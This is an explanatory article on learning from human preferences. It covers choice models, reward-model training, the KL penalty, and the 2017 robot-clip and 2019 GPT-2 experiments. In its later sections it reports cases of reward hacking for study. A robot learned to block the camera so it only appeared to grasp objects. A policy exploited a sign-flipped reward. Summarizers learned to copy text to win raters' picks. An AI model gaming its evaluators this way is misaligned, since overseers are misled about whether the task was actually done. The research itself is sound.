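# Learning what users prefer by asking them to choose between responses

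## How a choice between answers becomes a score

Learning from preferences trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. A person sees two or more responses to the same request and picks the best. Developers use many of these choices to fit a model that scores any response, then train the system to produce responses that score highly. They usually call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers applied it to a simulated robot in 2017, and to summarizing text and following general instructions within about five years. Chatbot companies now also collect choices from ordinary users.

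The method exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. For example, a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg and gets three answers. Answer A is a paragraph with times for soft and hard yolks. Answer B gives the same times as a bulleted list and adds that they are for large eggs. Answer C is a single line telling the user to boil the egg until it is done. The user clicks on B.

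The user's request is the prompt, and each answer is a response. A choice query shows someone two or more responses and asks which is best. It is a pairwise comparison if there are two responses, and a multiway choice if there are three or more and the person picks one. Anyone who answers choice queries is a rater, whether a paid worker or a user. The stored record of prompts, responses and choices is the preference data. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which gives each response a single number, its score. They then train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to obtain higher scores.

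### Why a choice and not a mark out of ten

A designer could instead ask the user to mark each response out of ten. In principle, marks give more information than a choice. If the user gives B a 9, A an 8 and C a 2, the designer can see that C is far behind, whereas a click on B would show only that the user preferred B to the others.

People use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict rater would give response A a 6 and response B a 5, while a lenient rater would give them a 9 and an 8. Both prefer A. But if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, A gets a 6 and B gets an 8, so B looks better. A choice query shows both responses to the same person, so that person's strictness cancels out.

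In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described the same effect within one person. Someone who looks at two handwriting specimens in an unusually generous mood will see more excellence in both. He also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look a little worse. He thought this contrast was slight for complicated material such as handwriting, so a comparison is not perfectly neutral, but it removes a large source of error while adding only a small one.

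The larger drawback is that a single choice doesn't show how strongly the rater preferred one response to the other. We can estimate that only from repeated comparisons. If raters prefer one response 95 times in 100, the gap is wide, and if they prefer it 55 times in 100, the gap is narrow. The mathematics converts these frequencies into distances between scores.

### Where the two formulas come from

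Thurstone began from the fact that people shown the same pair of specimens on different days sometimes change their answer. He supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value, following a bell curve, and that the person picks whichever specimen made the stronger impression that time. The further apart the two typical values are, the less often the choice flips. In his simplest case, where all specimens have the same spread and the impressions do not influence each other, the distance between two specimens is 1.41 times z, where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed share of wins. The method depends on inconsistency, because if raters never wavered or disagreed, their choices would give the order of the specimens but not the distances between them.

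In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry worked with a simpler rule, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Each item has a positive strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Food technology, marketing research and sport were the main places where people put such comparisons to work, according to Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later survey of the field. Reward models use the same rule with one change of notation. The strength becomes exp(score), which lets a score take any value, positive or negative, and the probability then depends only on the difference between two scores:

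P(A over B) = exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people's choices follow this curve. There is no single reason to prefer it to Thurstone's bell curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several separate justifications and adds a formal one, that this is the simplest model of pairwise comparisons under a particular measure of simplicity and some plausible constraints.

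The extension to three or more options comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose book *Individual Choice Behavior* appeared in 1959. From a short axiom he derived what Decision Science News, a website on decision research, calls the ratio rule: the chance of picking an option is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on offer. With scores in place of strengths, this becomes

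P(A from A, B and C) = exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B) + exp(score C))

With two options, Luce's formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. With three, it makes a stronger assumption, that the odds of picking A over B do not depend on whether C is shown. If people pick A over B in the ratio 5 to 3 when they see only those two, then under the formula they must still pick A and B in the same ratio when C is added.

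That assumption can fail. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) recount the best-known counterexample, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. A traveller can take a yellow bus, a red bus or a train, and is equally likely to pick either option when offered any two of them. Luce's rule then assigns all three the same strength, so each has a one-third chance of being chosen when all are available. But a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of a bus would presumably still take the train about half the time.

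The same thing can happen with responses, since a policy often writes near-copies. Suppose 62% of raters prefer A to B, and they must choose among A, a near-copy of A, and B. If A's supporters split evenly between the two copies, each copy gets 31% of the choices and B gets 38%. Scores fitted to these choices would rank B above A, even though most raters prefer A to B. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem. Even without copies, the assumption can also fail when raters' tastes are divided.

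### One pick, worked through

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.0, B a score of 0.5 and C a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, which add up to 5.37. Dividing each exponential by the total gives A about a 51% chance of being picked, B 31% and C 19%. If the choice is only between A and B, the score difference of 0.5 gives A a 62% chance. The odds of A over B are 1.65 to 1 with or without C, as Luce's assumption requires.

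The user picks B, to which the model had given a 31% chance. Training now adjusts the scores so that this pick becomes less surprising. The standard objective is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual pick, added up over all the preference data. For pairs, Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the quantity to minimise as

−log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)

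where σ stands for the logistic function. For a multiway choice, Luce's formula takes the place of σ.

Calculus shows how to adjust each score. The chosen response's score is pushed up by 1 minus its predicted chance, and every other score is pushed down by that response's own predicted chance. When the user picks B, the pushes are 0.69 up for B, 0.51 down for A and 0.19 down for C, which add up to zero apart from rounding. Each push is multiplied by the step size, a small number that the developer sets. With a step size of 0.1, and if training could move the three scores freely, A's score would fall to about 0.95, B's would rise to about 0.57 and C's would fall to about −0.02. B's chance would rise from 0.31 to 0.33.

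A surprising pick moves the scores more than an expected one. If the user had picked A, the push on A would have been only 0.49. If the user had seen only A and B and picked B, the push would have been 0.62 up on B and 0.62 down on A, and C's score would not have changed.

Over many picks, the pushes balance. Suppose raters choose B 31% of the time, as predicted. Then B gets an upward push of 0.69 in 31% of cases and a downward push of 0.31 in the other 69%, and the two cancel. Scores that can move independently settle where the predicted chances match the observed frequencies, but the scores in a real reward model can't move independently.

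### Why one choice also moves similar responses

Developers build a reward model by adding a small final layer to a language model. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers that represent features of the text, and the added layer combines them into one score, as Lambert describes. The same network scores every response to every prompt, so training that changes one response's score also changes the scores of similar responses. The reward model can therefore score new responses that the policy writes, which a table of scores for rated responses could not do.

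A toy version with two features makes this concrete. Let the first feature be 1 if a response gives cooking times and 0 if not, and let the second be 1 if it uses bullet points. Let the network compute

score = 1.0 × (gives times) − 0.5 × (uses bullets)

As before, A scores 1.0, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. A gives times in a paragraph, B gives times in bullets, and C has neither times nor bullets. With a step size of 0.1, the pushes from the choice of B raise the weight on bullets by 0.1 × 0.69, from −0.50 to −0.43, because only B has bullets. The weight on times rises by only 0.1 × (0.69 − 0.51), or about 0.02, because A also has times and was not chosen.

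Bullets now add about 0.07 more to the score of any response that has them, including responses to questions about tax law. The push on A was downwards, but its score still rose by 0.02 because A shares its cooking times with B, the winner. B's score rose by 0.09, so the gap between them still narrowed.

The user may have picked B because it mentioned large eggs, which were the eggs in the pan, but the preference data record only the choice, not the reason. The toy network has no feature for egg size, so most of the credit went to the bullets, which the user may not have noticed. A real network has thousands of features, and training also changes how the lower layers compute them, so the credit is spread more widely and is harder to see. Responses are then "similar" if the network's internal features for them are similar, which need not match what a reader would call similar.

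More data helps with some of this. If bulleted responses are no more likely to be useful than others, the accidental increases and decreases in the score for bullets roughly cancel over thousands of picks. But if useful responses also tend to be bulleted, the picks alone cannot separate usefulness from bullets, and the reward model can keep rewarding the formatting. Developers also can't simply train for longer on the same picks. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the preference data only once, because further passes lead to overfitting, where the network fits the peculiarities of particular examples.

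### What the policy does with the score

Once the reward model exists, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If only the score counted, the best policy for the egg question would write A every time. Maximizing the score alone would be a poor idea even if everyone liked A, because the score is only an estimate, and an unconstrained policy will end up producing strange texts that the reward model overrates.

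Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a cost on the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the move: for each response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability, then average over the responses that the new policy writes. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Training then maximises

average score − β × divergence

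where the weight β sets the price of moving. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can bring no gain, which means that score − β × log(new probability / original probability) has the same value for every response. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = original probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β) and renormalises.

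Suppose the original model wrote A, B and C equally often. The best policy then depends on β as follows.

| Response | Score | Original | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

At β = 1, the policy produces each response exactly as often as the model predicts raters would pick it. At lower values of β, it produces the favourite more often than raters would pick it. At β = 0.1, it almost never produces the other two, including B, which 38% of raters would prefer to A.

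Setting β = 0.5 also shows why the optimum is a mixture. Writing A every time gives an average score of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.55, for a net of 0.45. That is worse than leaving the original model alone, which gives an average score of 0.50 with no penalty. The mixture of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives an average score of 0.79 and a penalty of 0.13, for a net of about 0.65.

The original model's probabilities matter as much as the scores. If the original model wrote A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, then at β = 0.5 the best policy would write A 34% of the time, B 38% and C 28%. B would be the most common response even though A has a higher score. A response that had zero probability under the original model stays at zero, however high its score.

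Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning approaches the same optimum by trial and error, and later methods use the formula to train the policy without a separate reward model.

### What choices cannot fix

Adding 100 to all three scores leaves their differences unchanged, so every predicted choice and every training step stays the same. The best policy also stays the same, because the extra factor exp(100/β) appears in every term and renormalisation removes it. Scores of −9, −9.5 and −10 describe the egg answers as well as 1.0, 0.5 and 0 do. Lambert notes this property of the Bradley–Terry model, and Thurstone had encountered it in 1927, when he took one specimen as the zero of his scale because the origin was arbitrary.

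A score therefore shows only how a response compares with the others, not whether it is good. If all three responses told the user to boil the egg for an hour and differed only in clarity and tone, raters might still choose them in the same proportions of 51, 31 and 19, and the reward model would then assign the same three scores. Without a "none of these" button, raters can't indicate that all the responses are bad.

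The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, a score of 3 for an answer about eggs and a score of 1 for an answer about taxes do not show that the egg answer is better, because no rater compared the two directly. A developer who discards every response below a fixed score is relying on differences between prompts that raters did not directly test.

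The unit of the scale depends on how consistent the choices are. A difference of 1 means that about 73% of choices go one way. If raters become more careful and prefer A to B 90% of the time instead of 62%, the difference grows from 0.5 to 2.2, though neither response has changed. At 99% it is 4.6. If A wins every time in the data, a larger difference always fits better, so training will keep widening the gap until something else stops it.

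The 62% is ambiguous too. Each rater might pick A 62 times out of 100, or 62% of raters might always pick A and the rest always pick B. If each rater answers each query only once, the preference data look the same either way.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is justified, and whether order is enough

Early work on RLHF adopted the Bradley–Terry model without stating what must be true of raters for it to hold. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of sufficient assumptions. Every response has a fixed true value for its prompt. A rater sees that value plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the higher sum. Across raters, the difference between a rater's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model. Here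 the randomness comes from which rater is drawn, whereas Thurstone began with one person's changing impressions, but the paper notes that other explanations lead to the same formula.

A harder problem is the shortage of comparisons. The classical theory suits a tournament in which every player meets many opponents. Sun and colleagues cite a public site for chatbot comparisons that ranked 130 models on more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 matches per model. In preference data for a reward model, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N × log N, so under the classical theory reward modelling should not work.

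It can work because all responses share one network. Sports statisticians face a similar problem with a team that has yet to play, and they estimate its strength from features such as its line-up. A statistician added features to the Bradley–Terry model as early as 1973, and a reward model does the same with features of text, although sharing the network can also wrongly credit bullet points. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, a suitable network's scores approach the true values, up to an added constant. The proof assumes that the true value varies smoothly with the features, and that few comparisons are so lopsided that one side almost always wins. It also takes the features as given, so it does not guarantee accurate scores when the features omit what raters cared about.

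They also argue that developers may not need accurate distances between scores. Suppose a system writes 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N sampling. Doubling all the scores, or squaring them if they are positive, would change the predicted choice probabilities but not the winner. For this purpose, it is enough for the reward model to put responses in the right order. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of the work, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) therefore ask only for a reliable ranking signal, not accurate comparison probabilities.

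This allows simpler methods, such as breaking up the pairs, labeling each response "won" or "lost", and training an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the text's features. The classifier's confidence that a response won then serves as that response's score. Sun and colleagues compared this method with the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 runs, which covered six language models, two sets of prompts published by Anthropic, 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and label error rates from about 5% to 38%. They judged each reward model by the quality of the response it picked from 500. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

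They also tried comparing responses to different prompts. This improved the results, most of all when the responses to a single prompt were close in quality, because raters make fewer mistakes when the gap is wide. In a calculation with bell-shaped scores, raters label about 67% of pairs correctly at one level of spread and about 84% when the variance is ten times as large. The proof, however, works best for pairs that are close in value. A pair with a wide gap is easy to put in order but reveals little about the size of the gap, so the best pairs depend on whether the developer needs to know the order of the responses or the distance between them.

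An existing reward model, not a person, made all the choices in these experiments, and the experimenters added errors according to the logistic formula. The classifiers' success is more impressive in one respect, because they beat the Bradley–Terry model on data that fitted its assumptions. But the experiments cannot show whether people's choices follow the formula. The result on different prompts calls for particular caution. A person might reasonably be unable to say whether an answer about eggs is better than one about taxes, while a reward model can compare their scores. If that model was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, as is usual, its training did not determine the difference between those two scores.

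The order of the scores is enough for best-of-N sampling, but the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also uses their sizes. Doubling every score in the egg example leaves the order unchanged, but at β = 0.5 it raises the policy's share of A from 67% to 87%, the same effect as halving β.

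## Comparing video clips of a simulated robot

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to train neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Earlier systems had learned from comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. The networks in the 2017 paper needed far more practice than anyone could watch, and raters judged less than 1% of it.

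In this experiment, a response is a clip of one to two seconds, and the policy is the network that controls the robot. The two clips have no shared prompt and usually start from different situations, so a rater may have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one that is falling over.

### The loop

Three processes run at the same time. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the policy that controls the robot to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts. The second cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a rater. The third refits the reward model to the rater's answers, which changes the rewards used to train the policy.

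The reward model scores each time step separately. A 1.5-second robot clip has 15 to 60 time steps, and the clip's score is the sum of their scores. The difference between the two clips' scores then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The rater never says which moment mattered, so the model has to learn this from many clips.

Raters could answer "left", "right", "equal" or "can't tell". The software stored "left" as the weights (1, 0), "right" as (0, 1) and "equal" as (0.5, 0.5). It discarded pairs marked "can't tell", and the Atari instructions asked raters to avoid that answer unless they were truly confused. The weights multiply the logarithms of the predicted chances that the rater prefers each clip. A tie therefore fits best when both chances are 50%, so training on a tie moves unequal scores closer together.

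### Allowing for careless answers

Raters took three to five seconds over a typical query, and at that speed people sometimes press the wrong key. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the scores grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people slip at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. They therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so if the Bradley–Terry formula gives a clip the chance p, the predicted chance becomes

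0.9p + 0.05

which never exceeds 0.95 or falls below 0.05.

Suppose a rater carelessly picks the clip with the lower score. The table shows how hard that answer pushes on the two scores, in the same units as in the egg example.

| Gap between the scores | Push without the allowance | Push with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Without the allowance, a slip shifts the scores most when the right answer is most obvious. When the two clips' scores differ by 5, it takes about 148 correct answers to balance one slip. With the allowance, it takes 17, and the number stays below 19 however wide the gap becomes. If raters slip once in every 20 answers, the formula without the allowance settles at a gap of about 2.9 even if one clip is vastly better, while the formula with the allowance lets the scores move further apart.

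The drawback is that when the reward model is confidently wrong, a correct answer looks exactly like a slip and also has almost no effect. The 10% was also an assumption. Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time, but they never removed the allowance, so we don't know how much it helped.

### Choosing which clips to show

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models to find the queries that would be most informative. They trained each model on a different random sample of the answers. All three predicted the winner of about ten times as many pairs as the rater would see, and the software picked the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the rater's answer will count against at least one of them, whereas if all three give it 90%, the answer will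 probably change little.

In some tasks, picking the pairs on which three networks' predictions differed most worked worse than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called their measure a crude approximation and said that ideally they would estimate how useful each answer would be. A program answered the queries in these tests by comparing the clips' true rewards, so confused raters cannot explain the failure. Perhaps the selected pairs show behavior unlike most of what the policy does, but the paper doesn't test this.

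A more careful measure is information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) computes it as the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Suppose three models give the left clip a 52%, 48% and 52% chance of being preferred. Their predicted winners split two to one, the most that three models can disagree, but each prediction is close to 50%, so the information gain is only about 0.001 bits. If the chances are 95%, 95% and 5%, the winners split the same way, but the information gain is about 0.65 bits.

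The calculation needs many plausible reward models, and training each one separately takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty along a small number of directions in which the network's parameters can vary, and use it to sample as many models as they need. In simulated control tasks, their method ran much faster than the standard alternatives and needed no more answers, sometimes fewer.

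Researchers have applied the same ideas to language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps one language model fixed and trains an ensemble of small scoring layers on top of it, so that the spread of their scores measures uncertainty with little compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) compares the current best response with either another strong candidate or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

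Choosing queries actively may not work much better than choosing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method picked pairs by the policy's uncertainty and then by the margin between their rewards, but random selection with the same budget proved hard to beat. A modern language model may already write responses so varied and relevant that a random pair is a good query. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compared ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a network already tuned for reward modelling.

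Choosing carefully which clips to compare could save only a little time and money in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Careful selection would matter more if each answer needed an expert's time.

### What the raters taught

The experiment covered eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a programmed reward, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure the results. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen so the reward model could not use it.

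In the robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward, but was less stable. For comparison, a program also provided synthetic labels without errors. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. On Ant, a four-legged robot, however, human labels worked clearly better. The people giving them had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this helped more than the similar bonus in the programmed reward.

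The Atari games were harder. Raters answered 5,500 queries per game, and training on their answers often worked about as well as training on 3,300 synthetic labels. In Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human answers did better than the standard algorithm trained on the true reward. That algorithm rarely passes another car by luck, while the raters rewarded any progress towards passing one.

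These comparisons use a single run for each human-trained policy and the average of three or five runs for each of the others. Contractors also worked at uneven hours, and one disrupted progress on one of the robots by departing from the usual schedule.

The backflip is the better-known result, because no programmed reward existed for it. The researchers themselves answered about 900 queries in under an hour, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip. The formula worked, but it produced a less elegant flip.

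The timing of the comparisons mattered, as well as their number. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and stopped updating the reward model, the results were poor. Early clips show only what an untrained policy does, so the reward model learns only part of the task, and the policy then moves into situations that no rater has judged. In Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets raters mark such behaviour down once it appears.

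Raters cannot spot a failure that looks like success in the video. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped raters judge depth.

A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), combined the comparisons with recordings of expert play, so that the policy could first imitate the experts and then improve on them.

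### Rewards collected or decisions made

Christiano and colleagues added up the scores of the steps in each clip, which assumes that a rater prefers the clip that collected more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people instead judge how good the decisions were.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and it starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The robot loses 2 points in both clips, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although most people would surely pick the first.

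Knox and colleagues measure the difference with regret, the amount of future reward that a decision gives up compared with the best one available. Write V(s) for the most reward the robot can collect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) for what it collects if it takes action a first and then acts perfectly. The two models are

summed reward: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(total reward 1 − total reward 2)

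regret: P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(total regret 2 − total regret 1)

where the regret of each step is V(s) − Q(s, a) and σ is again the logistic function. Walking towards the goal has no regret. Each step away costs 2 points, one for the step and one for the step back, so the second clip has a regret of 4. The regret model then gives the first clip a 98% chance.

The models also differ when the outcome depends on luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has collected a large reward through a poor decision, so the summed-reward model rates the purchase highly and the regret model does not.

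To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known rewards, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average prediction loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. The summed reward model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%, so regret fits better but neither predicts individual choices well. Regret also needed less data. It led to a near-optimal policy more often with 18 to 91 preferences, while both models always did with about 180 or more. If anything, the comparison favored summed reward, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it.

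This was one simple game, and the regret model depends on raters being able to recognise a good decision, which is doubtful when they know little about the task.

The wording of the question may matter as well. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked some people which path they preferred and others which had "better immediate outcomes". The second question moved choices slightly but significantly towards summed reward, though each group had only nine people. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect in the same game. The 2017 instructions told raters to judge only what they saw in the clips and to pick the one in which "better things happen", which is close to the wording about outcomes. Those raters may therefore have followed the summed-reward model more closely than the players of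 the delivery game did.

If people do judge decisions, a developer who fits the summed-reward model gets a number for each step that approximates the optimal advantage rather than the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The optimal advantage is regret with the sign reversed. In the example, the true reward is −1 for a step in either direction, but the fitted number is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

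A policy trained on the exact advantage still learns the best behaviour, and more easily, because the number for each step already measures whether the decision was good. Knox and colleagues think this helps explain why the usual method works so well despite describing people poorly. But the fitted numbers contain errors, and if they add up to more than zero around a loop, the policy can gain by repeating it forever. The numbers also depend on the setting. A new wall could turn a step towards the goal into a mistake, while the true penalty for a step would still be 1.

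Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most of this difference disappears for language models, because developers usually treat a whole response as a single step. It could return when raters judge long conversations, where an early reply affects what can happen later.

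## Picking the best of four texts and ranking up to nine

The raters in the robot experiment could compare two clips in a few seconds. Comparing texts takes longer, because a rater has to read the prompt before judging the responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) therefore asked raters to pick the best of four responses, so that they could judge four responses instead of two after reading the prompt once.

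The team worked at OpenAI and included three of the 2017 paper's authors. They trained a language model on four tasks: continuing a passage from a book in a happier style, continuing it in a more vividly descriptive style, summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and summarizing Reddit posts. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the raters.

An earlier version of the experiment asked raters to mark texts from 1 to 10, which caused three problems. Good raters used the scale differently from one another. When most marks were 7s and 8s, a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The marks also drifted during training, because raters adjusted to the changing texts.

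### From GPT-2 to the tuned model

The starting point was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict text from web pages. For the two style tasks, the team first trained it further on books. The rest of the process had five steps:

1. GPT-2 wrote four responses to each prompt, and a rater picked the best.
2. The team made a reward model from a copy of GPT-2 by adding a final layer with random weights, then trained it in a single pass over the picks.
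3. They shifted and rescaled the scores so that GPT-2's own responses had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since the picks alone leave the zero point open.
4. Another copy of GPT-2 became the policy. It wrote 2 million responses, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely, subject to a KL penalty.
5. In some runs, raters also judged new responses from the policy during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

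In step 2, the team fitted the scores to the picks with Luce's formula. If the reward model first gives all four responses the same score, a pick pushes the chosen response's score up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25, even if one of those was nearly as good as the chosen response and another was gibberish.

In the style tasks, raters judged only the style, and the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty in a test with an artificial sentiment score, the policy wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!". In the main style runs, they adjusted the penalty's weight during training to hold the divergence near a target of 10 for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. A divergence of 10 means that the policy typically makes its own continuations about 22,000 times as likely as GPT-2 did. Spread over the 24 tokens (words or pieces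 of words) in a continuation, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

### Five thousand picks for a change of style

For the style tasks, 5,000 picks were enough. The team compared models on 1,024 book excerpts, with three raters voting on each. Raters preferred the tuned model to the original in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Four times as much data hardly helped, since the model trained on 5,000 picks won 48% of the time for sentiment and 47% for descriptiveness against a model trained on 20,000. Collecting new picks during training made no clear difference either.

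In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some documents. The paper shows three random continuations from each model. The constable smiles in all three from the model tuned for sentiment and in none from the original model.

A language model trained on a lot of fiction probably already has features for cheerful text, so the reward model only has to learn to use them. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models learned to recognise sentiment from very few labeled examples. The human picks still carried information that a ready-made measure lacked. Raters preferred the policy trained on those picks in 77% of cases over one trained on the score of a classifier that tells favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones.

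The reward model also learned what raters disliked, including sexually explicit text, which they had instructions to treat as strongly negative. During one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the score, so training favoured the responses that the reward model rated worst. The error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The policy soon wrote only explicit text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

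### Agreement on the best of four

Two people choosing at random among four responses agree 25% of the time. To measure actual agreement, the team sent some queries to five raters, and two authors answered 100 of these queries for each of two tasks.

| Who answered | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a hired rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two hired raters | 38% | 46% |

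These figures come from the paper's table. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters, which seems to be a mistake. Either way, the hired raters agreed with each other, and with the authors, much less than the authors agreed among themselves.

An agreement rate of 38% sounds close to guessing, but it understates how often each rater is right. Suppose one response really is the best, and each rater picks it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two raters then agree with probability

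q² + (1 − q)²/3

which equals 38% when q is about 56%, and 62% when q is about 78%. On this simple assumption, a hired rater found the best of four more than half the time. Training could work well with such raters, because random errors cancel out over thousands of picks. In the summarization tasks, however, the errors were not random.

### Summaries that copy

The main summarization models used 60,000 picks, and raters judged new summaries as the policy changed. The table shows how often the tuned model's summary won a vote of three raters against alternatives.

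| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers by a wide margin but lost to a procedure that needs no model. It had mostly learned to copy. In its summaries, 71% of the sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles came word for word from the source.

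The model copied selectively. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a preamble, such as a label followed by a colon. The model may not have learned this from raters, since GPT-2 also tended to skip such openings before tuning.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to mark down summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but not to mark down copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before tuning, and its copied sentences were accurate, so raters picked them and training made copying more common. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the tuned model's were accurate 26 times for Reddit posts and 29 times for news. Those from the model that imitated human-written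 summaries were accurate only 8 and 19 times, because it often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false.

But this does not explain why raters also rejected the human-written summaries. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to those summaries 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers disagreed and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

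The other explanation is that raters took a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in an article is much quicker than judging whether a summary is faithful and complete. Raters want to work quickly, and OpenAI describes the rule they could follow as "if the summary copies, then select it".
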